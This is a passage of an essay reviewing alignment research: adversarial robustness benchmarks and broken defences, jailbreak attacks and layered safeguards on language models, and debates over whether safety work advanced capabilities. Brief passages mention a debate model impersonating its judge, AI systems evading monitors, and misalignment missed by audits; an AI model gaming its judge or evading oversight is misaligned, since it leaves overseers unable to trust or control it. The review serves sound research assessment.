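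Anthropic's next milestone after the 2023 experiment, applying the method to a commercial model, has been *reached*. The by-products are steering vectors, probes that take little compute, and the tracing of single answers, and auditors already use some of them before a model is released. Enumerative safety is *not reached but still pursued*. Google DeepMind has stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering, but others have not. The best published dictionaries cover a small but unknown fraction of one layer's features.

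Amodei's aim of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 is also *not reached but still pursued*. About 3 months remain if "by 2027" means by the start of that year, and about 15 if it means by the end. Anthropic's audits in 2026 missed the misalignment behind its models' cybersecurity incidents, which suggests that the company will miss the earlier date and probably the later one.

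## What did a decade of work on adversarial robustness achieve?

The probes from interpretability research worked well on kinds of request that were absent from their training data, but this doesn't show whether they would work against someone who knows about the probe and words a request to evade it. Researchers were asking much the same question about spam filters by 2004. Work on the adversarial robustness of deep neural networks began in 2013, with images.

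The adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues found that year were hard to reconcile with how well the same networks classified new pictures. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* suggested that such examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every ordinary picture, much as every point on a number line has a fraction close to it.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation, which is that networks behave too much like weighted sums. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a small picture by a weight of either 0.01 or -0.01 and adds up the results. Changing every number by 0.03, each in the direction that raises the total, moves the total by about 0.92. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.017, which is why testing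 with random noise rarely reveals the problem.

Aleksander Mądry and colleagues at MIT set out the goal most clearly in 2017. They wanted classifiers that resist small deliberate changes to their inputs, and called this "an important stepping stone towards fully resistant deep learning models", but set no deadline for either goal.

AI safety researchers already considered robustness a problem by then, but in a different sense. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues had asked how a system would cope with conditions unlike those of its training, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) classifies as an accidental problem. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks and three co-authors put robustness, this time including robustness to adversaries, first among four problems, ahead of monitoring, alignment and the safety of a system's surroundings. They concentrated on problems they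 expected to get worse as AI became more capable, or to become harder within the decade.

Adversarial robustness also bears more directly on alignment, because a reward model is a neural network and reinforcement learning searches for outputs that it scores highly, whether or not the outputs deserve it. When the model in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment learned to impersonate its judge, it had in effect found an adversarial example for the judge, although no attacker was involved.

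### Training on the worst case

The main defence is adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues tried in an early form and Mądry's team turned into a general method. It chooses the network's weights θ to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and f is the network. The loss L is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The change δ can alter each number in the picture by at most ε. The maximum is the loss under the most damaging change allowed, the expectation 𝔼 averages this loss over all the pictures, and the minimum means choosing the weights that make the average as low as possible. When ε is zero, this is ordinary training.

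Nobody can compute the maximum loss exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. A common method changes the picture in ten small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that this makes a training step take about nine times as much computation. The network learns to resist the changes this search finds, which may not be the worst ones.

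### One benchmark over eight years

The longest record is for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and an attacker may change each value by up to 8, or about 3 per cent of the range. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every entry with the same four attacks. The table gives the best result among methods published up to each year.

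| Year | Accuracy under attack | Same model on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |
| April 2026 | 73.7% | 93.7% |

An ordinary network on the same leaderboard correctly classifies 94.8 per cent of unaltered pictures and none of the attacked ones. Going from zero to 74 per cent is a real achievement, but the best score rose by 22 points in the first two years, by 8 in the next four, and not at all in the two after that. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranked the 2024 model first.

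Much of the later progress came from more training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. The runner-up in 2023 added 50 million synthetic ones, and the 2024 record-holder added 300 million. The problem also gets harder with more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, RobustBench's best model is right 42.7 per cent of the time under attack and 75.2 per cent otherwise.

Robust models also do worse on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with the best ordinary one, which is 99.5 per cent accurate. The robust models trailed it by 12 points on average, partly because researchers build them on older designs. Against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points. The ten most robust models trailed the best ordinary one by about 6 points. On pictures that nobody has attacked, the best ordinary model gets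 one in 200 wrong, and the 2024 record-holder gets about one in 16 wrong.

Many companies doubted that anyone would attack their classifiers, so they had little reason to accept twelve times as many errors. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but had no tools for dealing with them, and remarked that the subject "looks futuristic".

### What closing the gap would cost

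Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, asked whether more computing power would solve CIFAR-10. They trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the results. For data of perfect quality, it is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training examples and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays. They used the formula to choose a better balance between N and D, and one of the resulting models set the 2024 record.

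The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90 per cent, however much computation is used. Reaching about human level would require roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which the paper estimates would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. Its record-setting model had used a little over 10²¹. An extrapolation this long could be far off in either direction, and it assumes today's methods, but it does rule out simply scaling them up.

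Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best model to find out where the ceiling came from. Assuming people would have labelled the rest of the set correctly, human accuracy on the whole set averages 90.5 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had removed any clear sign of the labelled object or had made it look convincingly like something else, such as a horse that now looks like a dog. Mislabelling these pictures is hardly a failure of the classifier.

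Without those 727 pictures, the model scores 79.5 per cent and people score 96.5. The human baseline is weak evidence because it comes from only three raters, all from the team that built the model, and the attacks were designed to fool the network, not the raters. Still, a fault in the test seems to explain some of the gap on the leaderboard, but not most of it.

### Guarantees by adding noise

All these scores come from attacks, so they show only that the attacks people tried did not work. Certified robustness instead provides a proof that no change to the input within a given distance alters the classifier's answer. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee for randomised smoothing, the best-known method.

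The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that the network picks the leading class for a noisy copy, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Then the answer cannot change if the picture moves by less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

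where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

This works because a small shift in the picture barely changes the cloud of noisy copies around it. Moving the picture a distance r can lower the leading class's value of Φ⁻¹ by at most r/σ and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount. The leading class therefore stays ahead as long as 2r/σ is less than the difference between the two original values. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, those values are 2.33 and −2.33, and R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. At that distance, both classes could have a probability of one half.

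This guarantee holds for any network and against any attacker, which is much more than adversarial training can provide. But distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it by 1.74, so a radius of 1.16 only covers changing every number by up to about 5/255. A photograph for a larger classifier has about 150,000 numbers, and the same radius covers changing each of them by less than 1/255.

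More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities but makes the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers p_A. Cohen and his co-authors could guarantee correct answers within a distance of 0.5 for 49 per cent of the test photographs in ImageNet, a much larger collection. To estimate p_A, they ran the network on up to 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which is far too slow for most uses.

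RobustBench includes one model with a different kind of guarantee, which comes from working through the network layer by layer to calculate bounds on its output. On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of 8/255, the model provably classifies 32.2 per cent of the pictures correctly under any attack. The attacks tested leave 32.6 per cent correct, so stronger ones could lower that figure by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, the model recognises only 44.7 per cent of unaltered pictures.

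### The defences that did not hold

For years, researchers overestimated their progress. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a major machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on an effect that made the usual attacks fail without making the classifier robust. The three researchers defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

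Researchers who developed the next defences knew about this result, and many tried to test their defences against attacks designed to break them. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues tested 13 such defences from leading conferences and overcame all of them. The same year Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran a fixed set of attacks, without tailoring them to each model, on more than 50 published models. All but one had lower accuracy under attack than originally reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

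Four published defences, including two from major conferences, score below 2 per cent on the RobustBench leaderboard. By contrast, Mądry's team reported 45.8 per cent accuracy for its model under its strongest attack, and the model scores 44.0 per cent on RobustBench.

Most of these mistakes were probably honest. A successful attack shows that a defence is weak, but a failed attack may mean that the defence is strong, that the attacker was not good enough, or that the attack had a bug. The people who design a defence usually test it too, and they have a strong incentive to stop once their attacks fail.

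A defence needs to be tested by someone who understands how it works, wants to break it and has enough time to try. A standard set of attacks exposes careless claims and makes results comparable, but it gives only an upper limit on robustness. RobustBench therefore accepts outside evaluations and lowers an entry's score when someone finds a better attack.

Some reported gains still disappear under stronger testing. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added a processing step to the record-holding model and reported 75.3 per cent accuracy under attack. Stronger testing lowered this to 73.1 per cent, slightly below the original model's score. Bunzel still listed the higher figure as the best result in July 2026. RobustBench's organisers count more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and say it is still unclear which approaches really work.

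### Harder problems with language models

By the 2020s the field had turned to language models. In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, two of the field's best-known researchers, argued that the new problems are harder to define, solve and measure.

A successful attack on an image classifier is easy to define. The label is either right or wrong, and the limit on how much the attacker can change the image ensures that a picture of a cat still shows a cat. An attacker who targets a language model wants harmful text, and nobody has a formal definition of harm. There is also no natural limit on the input, because a model that should never give instructions for a weapon should not give them in response to any prompt.

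Adversarial training needs an automatic search for inputs that make a model fail. These searches work well on images, where pixel values can change gradually, but badly on text, which makes language models harder to defend. People still find better attacks on language models than programs do, so developers mostly train against attacks they already know.

Robustness is also hard to measure in language models. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judge makes mistakes. A defence that works much like the judge may get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a result may concern a version that no longer exists a few months later. Published defences for language models have often failed under stronger testing, as defences for image models did.

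Rando and colleagues address objections to their case. One is that the problem looks harder because researchers have finally moved from a toy problem to a real one. Another is that newer models do seem harder to attack than older ones, to which they reply that this is progress in typical cases and that most models still produce harmful answers under attack. They want researchers to say whether a paper is about a real security risk or about scientific understanding, and to study narrow, formal problems when the goal is understanding. They write that if the field cannot solve those, it has "little hope" with the broader ones.

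That last step is the weakest. The classifier in the CIFAR-10 problem must name a class for every picture, and its designers cannot change it after the attack begins. A company that runs a language model can refuse to answer, watch for repeated attempts, close an account, and repair a weakness once it learns of it. It may therefore be possible to protect such a service reasonably well without solving the formal problem. (None of this helps once a company has published a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without the protections.)

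### Safeguards in layers

The best evidence for the practical approach comes from safeguards that AI companies have put around their models. In 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described classifiers that screen what a user asks and what the model writes, and can stop an answer partway through. They trained the classifiers on examples that a language model generated from written rules about what is allowed.

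Anthropic tested its classifiers on 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The share of ordinary requests refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7 per cent more compute. Anthropic then invited the public to try to jailbreak the system in an eight-level challenge. Of the 339 people who took part over about a week, four got through every level.

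In January 2026 Anthropic reported on a successor that refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. It reduced compute by running a lightweight check on every conversation and sending only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. The system includes probes on the model's activations, a by-product of interpretability research.

If every attempt had an independent 4.4 per cent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts are not independent, and a company might notice the first dozen failures. But the 4.4 per cent figure is an average over attempts that Anthropic generated, and a determined attacker will not make average attempts.

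Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems protect users. But they worry that the systems are complicated and partly secret, so outsiders cannot test them as thoroughly as Athalye and Tramèr tested the defences for images. The public challenge partly addressed this objection, but the companies still choose what outsiders may test and when.

These safeguards draw more on the field's testing practices than on its mathematics. The field learned in 2018 and 2020 to publish error rates, invite attacks and report the ones that succeed. Researchers have also used the robust image classifiers to make networks easier to interpret, or as a starting point for training on other tasks, in work listed by RobustBench.

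### Were tiny changes the right problem?

Real attackers have no reason to stay within the 8/255 limit. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, draw on it or take another one. Researchers set the limit because they needed a rule that was easy to compute and kept the correct label the same, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that changes within the limit sometimes alter the correct label.

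Defenders of testing classifiers against invisible changes to images saw passing as a necessary condition for robustness, since a classifier that fails under invisible changes will surely fail under visible ones. They never claimed that the tests described real attackers. The tests also gave the field a score to compete on. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy leaves out. Classifiers that beat people on normal pictures could drop to random guessing under attack, which suggests that they were not recognising things the way people do.

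Both points are fair, and the choice was a good one scientifically, but it looks worse as preparation for AI safety. The way of testing carried over to language models, but researchers could have learned it from a more realistic problem, perhaps sooner. The mathematics of small distances has so far been of little use where the attacker can write anything. It is also of little use against an AI system trying to get past its monitor, the case that matters most for alignment, because such a system would not be limited to small changes either.

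The milestone, classifiers that stay accurate under small deliberate changes to their input, is *partly reached*. On the easiest standard benchmark, the best model correctly classifies about 74 per cent of pictures under attack, while people would get about 90 per cent right. It does much worse on harder benchmarks. The final aim, fully resistant models, is *not reached but still pursued*.

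## When agendas changed their goals after setbacks, was it learning or retreat?

All five agendas have changed their goals since they began. A new goal can be a sensible response to evidence, or it can spare researchers from admitting they failed. In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell the difference in science. He described a research programme as a hard core of claims its members refuse to give up, surrounded by assumptions they adjust when something goes wrong. He called a programme *progressive* if its adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions prove correct, and *degenerating* if the adjustments only protect the core from failure.

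Astronomy has an example of each kind of adjustment. By the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune about one degree from where he had predicted. In 1859 he proposed another unknown planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for it for decades without success, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit by replacing Newton's theory. Nobody could have known in advance which of Le Verrier's two planets was real, but astronomers could check both claims with a telescope.

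Lakatos allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its poor record. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit this standard rules nothing out, since any programme might recover later.

Alignment agendas mostly try to build things, so their new goals seldom predict new facts about nature. Four checks adapt Lakatos's idea to them, and the last one responds to Feyerabend:

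- **Announcement:** did people say that they had changed the goal, and why?
- **Danger:** would reaching the new goal still reduce the danger that motivated the old one?
- **Risk of failure:** does the new goal depend on claims that could turn out to be false?
- **Date or test:** will anyone know by some date, or from some test, whether it has failed?

A change that passes all four is learning, even if the new goal is smaller.

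### Five changes of goal

| Change | Announced? | Bears on the original danger? | Claims that could fail? | Date or test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI: from theory to policy | Yes | Yes | Few | No date; the test is whether governments agree to a halt |
| ARC: from ELK to mechanistic estimation | Yes | Yes, but indirectly | Yes | Both |
| Debate: from a training method to one part of a safety case | Partly | Yes, in limited settings | Yes | Tests, no date |
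| Interpretability at Google DeepMind: from full reverse engineering to proxy tasks | Yes | Only if the proxies are good | Yes, one task at a time | Tests, no date |
| Robustness: from image changes to safeguards against misuse | Partly | Yes for misuse, less clearly for misaligned AI | Yes | Tests, no date |

MIRI gave up on solving alignment in time and began to campaign for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. This was a retreat, because its claim that research is too slow is hard to refute unless someone builds a superintelligence safely. It was an honest retreat, since MIRI explained its reasons and stayed focused on the same danger. The verdict may be too harsh, because Lakatos's scheme gives no credit for leaving a failing programme, even though leaving may be the most rational thing its members can do. MIRI may also have reversed its position on building advanced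 AI. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo writes that, as he understands it, MIRI once used its doubts about aligning ordinary neural networks to justify trying to build advanced AI itself.

ARC's change of goal is the clearest case of learning. It replaced its search for an honest reporter with a search for explanations that predict a network's behaviour better than random sampling does. ARC predicted that this was possible for wide random networks and then did it, and Christiano has said roughly when he expects to know whether the larger plan is failing. However, ARC already believed it had the algorithm when it published the problem, so its prediction was less risky than Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune, and random networks are not the dangerous ones. Ngo also worries that engineers at OpenAI invoked Christiano's earlier theory for work that had little to do with it. He thinks the same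 could happen to ARC's work, though he has not studied it closely.

Debate's inventors hoped that training two systems against each other would make both honest. Researchers now present debate as one part of a longer argument that a system is safe, called a safety case. On balance this change was learning, because the safety case fails if any of its four claims is false, which gives debate more ways to be proved wrong, and because training experiments have given it some support. Much of the change did come through repairs such as cross-examination and the stability assumption, which looks like the degenerating pattern because every repair protects the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell. The one reservation is that a critic that invents errors would have counted against the 2018 hypothesis but is acceptable under the new goal as long as the answers improve.

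Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now measures its progress with tasks on today's models. It announced the change more frankly than any other group announced theirs. This too was learning, because the team had good evidence for the change. Sparse autoencoders had lost comparisons that the team expected them to win. The objection is that it is hard to say what result would show that the whole new approach was a mistake, because if a method does badly on one task, the team can try another method or another task.

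Many robustness researchers moved from defending image classifiers against tiny changes in images to stopping people from getting harmful answers out of language models. Unusually, the new goal is closer to a real danger than the old one was. Error rates and public challenges can also show when a safeguard fails. But the change was partly learning and partly a change of subject, because the field drifted towards language models as they became important, without first concluding that the image problem was solved or hopeless. The new safeguards also lack the proofs that certified robustness offers, and success against human attackers doesn't show that they would hold against a more capable AI system.

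### Do measurable tasks keep researchers honest?

Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers deceive themselves without proxy tasks, and their main example is their own work on sparse autoencoders. They concede that a team can over-optimise a proxy, continuing to improve its score without getting closer to the real goal.

A forum essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, calls their position a "hybrid pitch" because it keeps the tools of interpretability but judges them by whether they improve some chosen measure. The essay contrasts this with betting on full understanding, whose benefits nobody can specify in advance, and with pure pragmatism, in which only the measure matters. The hybrid is hard to keep stable. A team that judges its work only by the measure has no reason to prefer a probe when rewording the prompt works as well, while a team that values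 understanding for its own sake needs another standard besides the measure.

Sam Marks, who now leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, argued for measurable tasks in a comment on *What just happened?*. He thinks Ngo overestimates people's ability to recognise real progress by argument, and that applications are a good way to find out which insights are illusory. He also defends starting with simple methods, because if debate seemed to work and nobody had first studied plain RLHF, it would be unclear whether the debate had helped or only the human labels had.

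Ngo replied that the question "does this work?" has a very uninformative answer. He prefers research that starts from something surprising, such as grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule. He gives the example of Darwin, who was fascinated by beetles that other people found ordinary. Marks's argument is stronger for interpretability, because researchers there had spent years on features that looked insightful and then did worse than a simple probe. Ngo's advice applies better to choosing problems than to checking answers, and a team could follow Marks's advice for the checking.

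### Did alignment research advance the wrong thing?

Ngo's main charge, which is more serious than self-deception, is that from about 2016 the field came to accept almost any argument that a project would eventually help. He argues that this erased the boundary between alignment research and capabilities research, which enables AI systems to do more. He calls this "pragmatic alignment", a term that covers far more than Google DeepMind's approach to interpretability. His evidence in *What just happened?* is a history of the three leading companies, two of which he worked for.

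At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3. He argued in part that safety research needed a model that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. By 2021, several researchers who cared about alignment were working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. They thought a model would be more honest if it could look things up. A team member later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's success then brought many billions of dollars into AI.

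Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's inventors, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and in 2020 helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which Ngo considers important for the later Gemini models. Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant, the predecessor of Claude, as a way to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo finds this absurd because Anthropic was creating the system it then proposed to align.

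People also defended speeding up AI by arguing that unused easy improvements create an "overhang". Someone will later make those improvements all at once, they argued, and the sudden jump will be more dangerous than steady progress. Ngo objects that people used this to justify faster algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back. Marks agrees that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. Another commenter defends them as arguments about how fast AI would pass through the most dangerous levels of capability, not when it would reach them. Starting early means having less hardware at each level, so progress through the dangerous ones should be slower and leave more time for safety work there.

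Ngo is confident that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intended should not have great power, though he is not sure that the acceleration was bad for the world.

### What the critics replied

A commenter on an earlier post in Ngo's series gave the simplest explanation, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI systems were weak. Drawing attention to powerful AI was also bound to tempt some people to race towards it. If this is right, the field could have reasoned honestly and still ended up with the same imbalance.

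Marks argues that much of what is visibly wrong with AI products is a failure of alignment, so progress on alignment will always make them easier to sell. In Marks's view, Ngo presents evidence of acceleration but leaves out the benefits. Today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and they reason in text that people can read. Marks thinks both are partly due to the choice of language models as the route to advanced AI. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of this to luck.

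Two other commenters disagreed about what Ngo should compare the record with. Both thought that, at today's level of capability, alignment was probably no worse off than it would have been with no alignment researchers. One of them expected that it was behind where it would have been if those researchers had all refused to work on capabilities. Ngo's history supports the second comparison much better than the first, because it covers what particular people built but little of what they prevented.

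Ngo has also had to correct his history. He had argued that RLHF mattered to ChatGPT's success, citing OpenAI's finding that raters preferred a model trained with RLHF to one more than 100 times larger. Beth Barnes pointed out that the training had probably fitted the model to those particular raters, and Ngo accepted that the true advantage could be much smaller. He withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper on how models improve with scale, after a commenter produced evidence that OpenAI had kept it private for about six months. When he learned that Yudkowsky had praised a follow-up to the first RLHF paper, he became slightly more inclined to think that RLHF was a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

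### What would decide between them

Marks says he would rethink his career if a careful account showed that prosaic alignment work, the kind that improves ordinary neural networks, had made things worse. Ngo thinks nobody can give that account reliably, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, and people guess in their own favour when their jobs depend on the answer. He now bases his argument on how much rationalising he sees, which is even harder to measure than harm. A former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team gave him some support, saying they had told the people involved that the honesty argument for WebGPT was bad.

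Some of the disagreement can be tested with measurements. *Safetywashing* found that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested were highly correlated with general capability, including benchmarks for the kind of alignment that RLHF targets, according to a co-author's comment on *What just happened?*. A higher score on one of the correlated benchmarks is therefore poor evidence of better alignment, because a more capable model would probably have scored higher anyway. The correlation doesn't prove that safety researchers advanced capabilities. Researchers could compare models of equal capability, with and without a given safety method, to see how much of the gain remains. Another commenter asked whether anyone had such data for the models of 2025 and 2026.

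Marks and Ngo also discussed how to judge the plan to align each generation of AI with help from the one before. For Marks, the plan is working if each generation does not take over and helps make the next one safe. Ngo objects that this gives no warning, because the plan can seem to be working until the takeover happens. He would ask whether an AI system gains more power for itself than people gain by deploying it. This is difficult to measure, but it could show that the plan is failing before a catastrophe happens.

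Ngo also wants individual researchers to say which beliefs their choices depend on, and to admit publicly when one turns out to be wrong. Marks offered a test of this kind for his own work, asking whether he would be glad for every AI developer to read it. He admitted that he publishes less than he used to, which he called "maybe a bad sign". He said some of his work is too mundane to publish, some involves Anthropic's private training methods, and some would also make competitors' models more valuable.

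## Why was progress slow, and did alignment advance by other routes?

All five agendas changed course after setbacks, and researchers disagree about why there were so many setbacks. The problems may be intrinsically hard, or too few people may have worked on them. The founders may have framed their goals before anyone knew what capable AI would look like, or researchers may have drifted towards easier questions. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different forecasts. For example, hiring more people should help a lot if the field is short of staff, but much less if the new researchers also drift towards easier questions.

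### Steam engines, Moon rockets and P versus NP

Olah drew a scale of how hard alignment might be. It runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (an unsolved problem in computer science), to impossible. The essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to place alignment on this scale by comparing the effort each problem has taken.

| Problem | Estimated person-years |
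|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo, 1903 to 1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, since 1971 (unsolved) | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, since 2001 (unsolved) | 3,600–27,000 |

Most of these estimates came from language models, and the estimates for AI varied widely. A figure of 10,000 person-years is near the middle of the range for AI. After that much work, steam engine safety was almost finished, while rocketry had barely moved beyond the German V-2. The essay's view is that alignment is harder than steam engine safety and probably easier than rocketry, and its guess is that alignment is 10 to 20 per cent done.

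That guess implies a date. If yearly effort grows at a steady 21 per cent, the total effort so far grows at the same rate. If progress is also proportional to effort, a field that has done a fraction f of the work needs another

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/f)}{\ln 1.21}$$

years, which is 8.4 years for f = 0.2 and 12.1 for f = 0.1. Doubling the growth rate to 42 per cent would shorten this to between 4.6 and 6.6 years. The answer doesn't depend on how many person-years people have already spent, which is convenient given how uncertain that number is. It does depend on the guess of 10 to 20 per cent, and nobody has a good way to check that.

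The amount of work spent on a problem is a limited measure of its difficulty. P versus NP has taken much less work than Apollo, but only because hardly anyone knows what work to do. If alignment is like Apollo, results should improve gradually as more people join. If it is like P versus NP, results may hardly improve until somebody has a new idea, and past progress would not help predict when that will happen.

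The best evidence that the problem is hard is that researchers with different methods, working on ELK, unsupervised probes and weak-to-strong training, all had trouble separating what is true from what a supervisor would say is true. Debate was meant to avoid this difficulty, but in 2025 Buhl and colleagues still started from the possibility that judging a superhuman system is "beyond humans' ability". Nobody has proved the problem insoluble, though. The negative theorems cover particular kinds of agent or particular sources of evidence, and a different approach could avoid them.

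### Where the people went

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 620 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety at 68 organisations. The figure of about 300 that people quoted in 2023 was his earlier estimate for 2022. Perhaps 100,000 people worked in machine learning at the time, or roughly 300 for every safety researcher. One academic objected that McAleese was counting the staff of AI safety organisations and missing many people elsewhere, and he agreed.

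Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) breaks the field down by type of work.

| Type of work | Estimated full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 2–20 |
| Heuristic explanations (ARC's approach) | 1–10 |
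| Safeguards around models in use | 100 or more |
| Iterative alignment (RLHF and its relatives) | more than 500 |

The review gives no figure for debate or for agent foundations as a whole. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry, so the ranges are rough. They also estimated that safety staff made up less than 5 per cent of the workforce at each of five leading AI companies and less than 1 per cent at one of them.

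These numbers are small for problems that the agendas' founders considered urgent. But headcount is a poor guide to which agendas did well. ARC and MIRI each got their best results from a handful of people, while the much larger efforts in reverse engineering and robustness are still well short of their goals. The goals differ in difficulty, so this comparison doesn't rule out that extra people helped.

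A better test is to add labour to one problem and see whether progress speeds up. Anthropic did this when it set AI agents to work on weak-to-strong training. The agents made rapid progress on a task with a clear score, but their best method did not clearly help a production model. Extra labour seems to help most when someone can tell whether an attempt has worked, which nobody can do for the hardest alignment problems.

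### Goals older than the technology

In 2019 the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun debated whether anyone would ever get an AI system to understand human values. According to *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, this seemed doubtful because leading systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing against itself, and it was unclear how such a system could learn what people care about.

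Language models learn from human writing, and a present-day model can explain why a world full of smiling animatronics is not what anyone means by happiness. Part of the value-learning problem that Soares and Fallenstein posed in 2014 therefore looks much easier, but only part, because a system can model what people want without having that as its goal. Agent foundations suffered most from bad timing. Its best-developed results concern agents that search for proofs or run for an unlimited time, but companies built other kinds of systems.

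Timing explains much less about the other agendas. ARC posed ELK in 2021 and Anthropic proposed enumerative safety in 2022, both after GPT-3. Debate is older, but its gains have been modest even though language models made it easier to test. If bad timing were the main cause of slow progress, agendas designed around language models should have done clearly better, and so far they haven't. Timing could become a problem again for probes and steering vectors, which assume that future AI systems will work roughly like present ones.

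### Under the streetlight

John Wentworth, whose theorem on translating between agents' concepts appeared in 2025, blamed most of the field for working on problems that are easy to make progress on instead of the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a postmortem published in December 2024, he compared these researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

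He thought this happened mainly through selection. Newcomers who attempt the hardest problems usually get stuck and have little to show for a year's work, while those who pick easier problems get papers, then grants, then students who pick similar problems. He wrote that people also flinch from the hard problem because they find it unpleasant, and persuade themselves that something more tractable will do. He wanted to recruit people with about the technical skill of a physics postdoc who would not flinch. He assumed the drift toward easier problems was real and did not try to convince anyone who doubted it.

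One reader argued almost the reverse, that the theoretical work Wentworth admired was detached from reality and that the field's greatest mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models. In this reader's view, researchers kept to theory because it was fun to speculate about and because its arguments had drawn them into the field. The reader also complained that theorists had assumed unlimited computing power and a strict boundary between an agent and its world. The second complaint is unfair to MIRI, which in 2014 listed the absence of such a boundary as one of its open problems. Someone else pointed out that the two sides might not mean the same thing by alignment, since stopping a chatbot from insulting its users is a different task from controlling a system that can outsmart everyone.

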